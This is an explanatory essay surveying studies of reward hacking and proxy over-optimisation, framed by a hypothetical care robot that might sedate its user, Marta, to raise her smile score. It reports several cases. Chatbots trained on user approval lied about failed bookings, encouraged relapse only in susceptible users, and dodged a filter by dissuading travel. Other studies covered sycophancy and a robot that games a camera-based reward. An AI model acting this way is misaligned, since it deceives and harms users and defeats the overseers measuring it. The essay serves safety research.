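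They also strengthened the agents in other ways. Finer control of a car's acceleration lowered the true reward and left the flawed one about the same. In Riverraid, where the flawed reward put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Only one of the experiments concerned perception. In the epidemic task, the agent saw test results rather than the true number of infections, so the researchers improved its information by testing more of the population. Its reward covered infections and restrictions but left out the political cost of the restrictions. With more testing, agents earned about the same flawed reward and slightly less true reward.

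The experiment improved the agent's perception but not its reward function, which is like giving the planner in Marta's robot a better camera while the old one still scores her smiles. It did not test a better detector, so it can't show whether one would make matters worse. The effect was also small and came from a single task, and the flawed reward hardly changed, so it isn't clear that the better-informed agents were exploiting it more.

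### A better judge

Chatbots allow a cleaner test, because their reward often comes from a separate model that researchers can enlarge without changing the chatbot. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran such a test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human rater. This model picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised a chatbot against one of the small models and scored the result with the large one.

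The large model's score rose at first and later fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the chatbot's original and optimised behaviour. The curves were then

picking the best of *n* answers: score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α describes the early gains and β how quickly the reward model's errors offset them. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The first curve peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β, so halving β without changing α doubles the distance the chatbot can safely go. That is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because *d* grows very slowly with the number of answers. A peak at 1,000 answers would move to about 50 billion. The researchers tested only up to 60,000, so the figure mainly illustrates the formula, but it shows how much extra search a better detector might allow. The curve still turns down eventually for any β above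 zero.

More training data also helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured by how much, using a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain a chatbot could reach grew roughly with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Over that whole range, √log *M* rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For a simplified version of the problem with normally distributed quality, they prove that

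gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the spread in quality, *K* is the KL divergence the designers allow, and *p* is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Aouad and colleagues conclude that *K* should grow with the logarithm of *M*, so a system that picks the best of *n* options can increase *n* roughly in proportion to *M*. If the same held for Marta's robot, ten times as many labelled afternoons would let it safely consider about ten times as many plans. In the staged-cue model, improving the detector allowed a wider search at a similar rate.

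Engineers can also keep retraining the reward model on the chatbot's latest behaviour. Gao's team calculated from their formula that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds would add β*d* log *k* to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. They didn't test this, but the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns. This gives some support to Byrnes's inclination to keep training the predictors. But the formula assumes that the judge stays reliable, and the robot may be able to influence the people who label Marta's afternoons.

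A stronger judge can help more than one would expect from its accuracy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a checklist for a good answer, and another model, the verifier, decided which items the answer met. A weak verifier agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of the medical items and 76 per cent of the scientific ones. A strong verifier agreed on 92 per cent of both.

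The researchers measured the share of the chatbot's newly credited items that the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions. With the strong one, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. In support of the optimists' view, the weak verifier gave about seven times as much undeserved credit overall as the strong one, although it had disagreed with the panel only two or three times as often before training.

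The same experiment also supports the pessimists. Even with a strong verifier, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained chatbot, while judges who ignored it preferred the chatbot as it was before training. Training had made the chatbot's answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A better verifier couldn't correct for what the checklist left out. Likewise, if Marta's engineers list only sleep, pulse and smiles, measuring all three perfectly still won't account for her savings.

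A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test can be worse for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained chatbots to write stories, using rewards from two kinds of judge. One kind gave its verdict immediately and the other reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories at every size. Yet training with the immediate judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings, according to a larger reference judge. In another test, training with a reasoning judge that was 79.2 per cent accurate produced a better writer than training with a later version that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

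That reversal is uncertain, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned and the reference judge was itself a quick one. When the researchers asked a different model to compare the stories, it preferred those from the quick judges' writers in only 42 of 80 cases. "Better" is also too strong a word, since in one setting 94 per cent of the winning writer's stories began with the same line. Larger judges generally trained better writers, so the experiment doesn't count against strong detectors, but it does give a reason not to choose one by its score on recordings.

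### A larger optimiser

Gao's team found almost no difference in how fast chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters over-optimised, although the larger one should do so faster if a stronger optimiser finds more of the judge's mistakes. The larger chatbot started with better answers and gained less, but the gap between the small and large reward models' scores was nearly the same for both chatbots, as was the distance at which quality peaked. Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but Mahmoud and colleagues later found the same pattern with three sizes, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Under the weak verifier, the undeserved share of new credit started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points at every size.

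Raychev and colleagues found that larger writers peaked earlier in training, but only with the reasoning judges. The largest writer peaked around step 130 and then declined, the next largest peaked around step 320, and the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. The largest also reached the highest peak, so it would have been the best of the four if someone had known when to stop training. With quick judges, larger writers did better.

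Some other recent results point in the opposite direction from those of Pan and colleagues. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents tests they can see, then checks their programs with hidden ones. Weak and strong models both do well on the visible tests. The strong models' scores drop less on the hidden tests, but every model still does worse on them. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models and better reward design both reduce hacking in systems that handle images as well as text. In the best combination, which used a 32-billion-parameter model, 11.9 per cent remained.

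One likely reason for the disagreement is that the rewards differ. A coding agent gets the highest possible score by passing every visible test, and honest work can achieve that, so a more able agent has less need to cheat. In the traffic task, stopping the car scored higher than any honest driving could. A robot whose reward rises with every extra smile is like the traffic agent, and capping the reward would make it more like the coding agent.

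The studies also differ in which part of the system they enlarge. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists Pan's agents among the cases where scale makes matters worse and Gao's reward models among those where it makes them better. These findings are compatible because Pan's concerns the optimiser and Gao's the judge. In a brain-like AGI, however, both might grow together. The closest parallel is a method of training chatbots without a separate reward model, in which a single network learns from comparisons between answers and also writes the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's curve fits this kind of training too, and that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less in this kind of training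 than one with 1 billion. That supports the optimists, but it is a single comparison between two fairly small models.

### The pictures that score highest

There are experiments behind Soares's remark about the most face-like face. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune (2015) searched for images that a classifier would score as highly as possible. They found abstract patterns and images resembling television static, which the classifier identified as particular animals and objects with more than 99 per cent confidence.

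To improve the detector, the researchers then labelled the fooling images as fakes, retrained the classifier on them and searched again. This helped very little with handwritten digits, where the search kept finding new nonsense images that the classifier accepted with 99.99 per cent confidence. The same repair worked much better on photographs in a thousand categories, where the classifier's median confidence in the new fakes fell from 88 to 12 per cent.

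A more systematic repair is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar et al., 2019) showed that changing an image to raise such a classifier's score produces a picture people can recognise. Maximising the score for "dog", for example, produces something that looks like a dog. The highest-scoring face therefore need not be static or green goo, but a convincing picture of a happy face still doesn't make anyone happy.

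These classifiers still make many mistakes, and they usually lose some accuracy on ordinary images. In a 2024 study of scaling and human robustness, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier that labelled about 74 per cent of small test images correctly under a standard attack. They predicted that larger models would level off at around 90 per cent. People also levelled off at about that rate, because some of the altered images really did look like something else.

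### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

The errors that matter for a robot may look ordinary. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses camera images to score how well the robot has followed an instruction. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts, and in 14.1 per cent it failed but opened the upper drawer further than the middle one. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the middle drawer instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

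An engineer who watched only the success rate would have been satisfied. Robometer also passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little. Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that limits how far a system moves from its original behaviour:

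new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(λ × score)

The larger λ is, the harder the training pushes. Suppose Marta's robot starts out really helping her in 20 per cent of its attempts, sedating her in 10 per cent and doing nothing useful in the rest. With some invented scores, its behaviour would change like this:

| Outcome | Score | Before training | λ = 2 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real help | 0.8 | 20% | 44% | 94% |
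| Sedation | 0.7 | 10% | 18% | 6% |
| Nothing useful | 0.1 | 70% | 38% | 0% |

Mild training about doubles the shares of both help and sedation, because both score higher than doing nothing. Harder training makes sedation rare, because the detector scores it slightly lower than help. But if sedation scored 0.85, its share at λ = 20 would be 58 per cent and would keep rising with λ. A small improvement in the detector can therefore have a large effect if it changes which of the two scores higher.

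The researchers used this reasoning to predict, before training on a second task, that trouble would arise in one of three arrangements of the cubes. The robot had to stack a particular cube on a block. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the predicted arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

They also tried the drawer policies on a physical robot arm. It opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials before training and in 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer, compared with 10 per cent after training on the simulator's record. This is direct evidence that training on a camera-based reward can make a real robot more prone to a mistake even as its success rate improves, though the training took place in simulation.

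They then repaired the reward by having Robometer score each attempt again on images in which every object the instruction didn't mention was back in its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer now looked the same as doing nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures stayed at about their starting level. With the same learner, the better detector clearly produced better results. But the repair relied on knowing which changes in the scene should earn no credit. For Marta, the engineers would have to know which causes of a smile shouldn't count, and they can't remove morphine's effect on her face by editing the picture.

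### Learning from faces

The closest experiment to Hibbard's plan took place in a science museum in Amsterdam. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues asked 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The visitors pressed one key to reward the agent and another to punish it while a camera filmed their faces. The researchers told some of them that their expressions would also train the agent, but only the key presses did, because reading faces reliably in real time was too difficult.

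Afterwards the researchers trained a neural network to work out from two seconds of video which key a person had pressed. It was right 66 per cent of the time for visitors who had no special instructions, 70 per cent for those who believed their faces counted, 73 per cent for those competing with family or friends, and 78 per cent when both applied. People moved their faces more when they thought the agent was watching or when they had somebody to beat. Marta might do the same, and learn that a broad grin brings her tea sooner. The cue would become easier to read, but the robot would be reading a signal meant for it rather than a spontaneous sign of how she felt.

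The researchers then replayed the recorded games and replaced the key presses with the network's guesses. In the three groups where these guesses were less accurate, the agent learned only slightly more than it did from random feedback. In the fourth group it scored around 10 points, compared with roughly 20 when the positive and negative labels were perfectly accurate. The agent learned more from the group whose faces were easier to read, as the optimists would expect, but the groups also differed in other ways.

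In this replay, however, the agent couldn't affect anybody's face. The expressions came from people watching a different agent, which they had trained with key presses, so the agent in the replay would have gained nothing by falling into a pit to make people laugh. Li and colleagues say that a live test was "not ready yet", partly because a person may smile for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. The experiment shows that faces contain usable feedback, but leaves open what happens when the agent can influence people's expressions.

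A few smaller systems have adjusted their behaviour using the cues they detect. Li and colleagues describe a robot tutor that used children's expressions as part of its reward, which its designers tested with 34 preschool children over two months, and a chess companion that learned which kinds of sympathy improved a child's mood. Other researchers have used an audience's laughter and smiles to adjust a robot's humour. All of these systems use cue-based proxies, and the tutor did adapt to individual children. But these robots were mostly choosing how to encourage, console or joke with somebody, so we can't learn much from them about a robot that can order drugs.

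### Learning from approval

Chatbots have far more options. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what chatbots learn when the reward is a user's approval. They had a chatbot that already had safety training talk to users simulated by other language models. Some users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as returning to drug use, and approved of answers that encouraged it. Others wanted to book a ticket through a system that failed, and disliked hearing about the failure.

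Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging the harmful plans and telling people that their bookings had succeeded. The training method found these answers simply by sampling at random and reinforcing whatever users approved of.

In a further test, only 2 per cent of the users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while it continued to give everyone else sensible advice. Feedback from the other 98 per cent did not prevent this because the chatbot could treat the two groups differently. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found little or nothing wrong with it.

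The researchers also tried to strengthen the detector by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had more trouble recognising this. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the safety tests.

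No real people took part, and the simulated users were easier to exploit than most real ones would be. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less if even a small minority of real users behave similarly. They also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because a chatbot usually has no information about the person rating it. Marta's robot, by contrast, has only one user and has learned more about her than anyone except perhaps Ines.

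A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had seemed helpful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

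The update had done well in automated evaluations and a small user trial. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes, so its explanation rests on informed judgement rather than measurement.

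Silver and Sutton could point out that the correction worked, since people complained and the company changed the system within days. But millions of people were using the same model and could compare their experiences, and the company was free to switch it off. If a robot flatters only Marta, the flattery might go unnoticed for much longer, particularly if she enjoys it.

### From a thumbs-up to a pulse

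People give approval ratings deliberately, unlike bodily cues. Marta can withhold a thumbs-up in protest or give one out of politeness, but she has little control over her pulse. Her pulse is therefore harder to influence with flattery alone, and some of the tricks that Williams's chatbot learned wouldn't work on it. But she also can't use her pulse to object, so a drug that slows her heart gets the same score whether or not she agreed to take it.

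Language models aren't brain-like AGI either. The chatbots in these experiments mostly learned from which of their answers scored well. Size could matter much more in a system that worked out how the judge functioned and planned around it. The rewards also depended on what the systems visibly did or wrote, not on what they believed about a person, so the experiments don't test Byrnes's proposal for a reward based on a system's thoughts.

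The effect of selection should carry over better, because it doesn't require language or a plan to deceive. If sedating Marta scores higher than most other things the robot tries, training will tend to make sedation more common, whether the score comes from her thumb or her pulse. The drawer experiment suggests that this can happen while the robot is becoming more helpful. Ines could then visit every week, find her mother better looked after each time, and have no reason to ask about the tablets.
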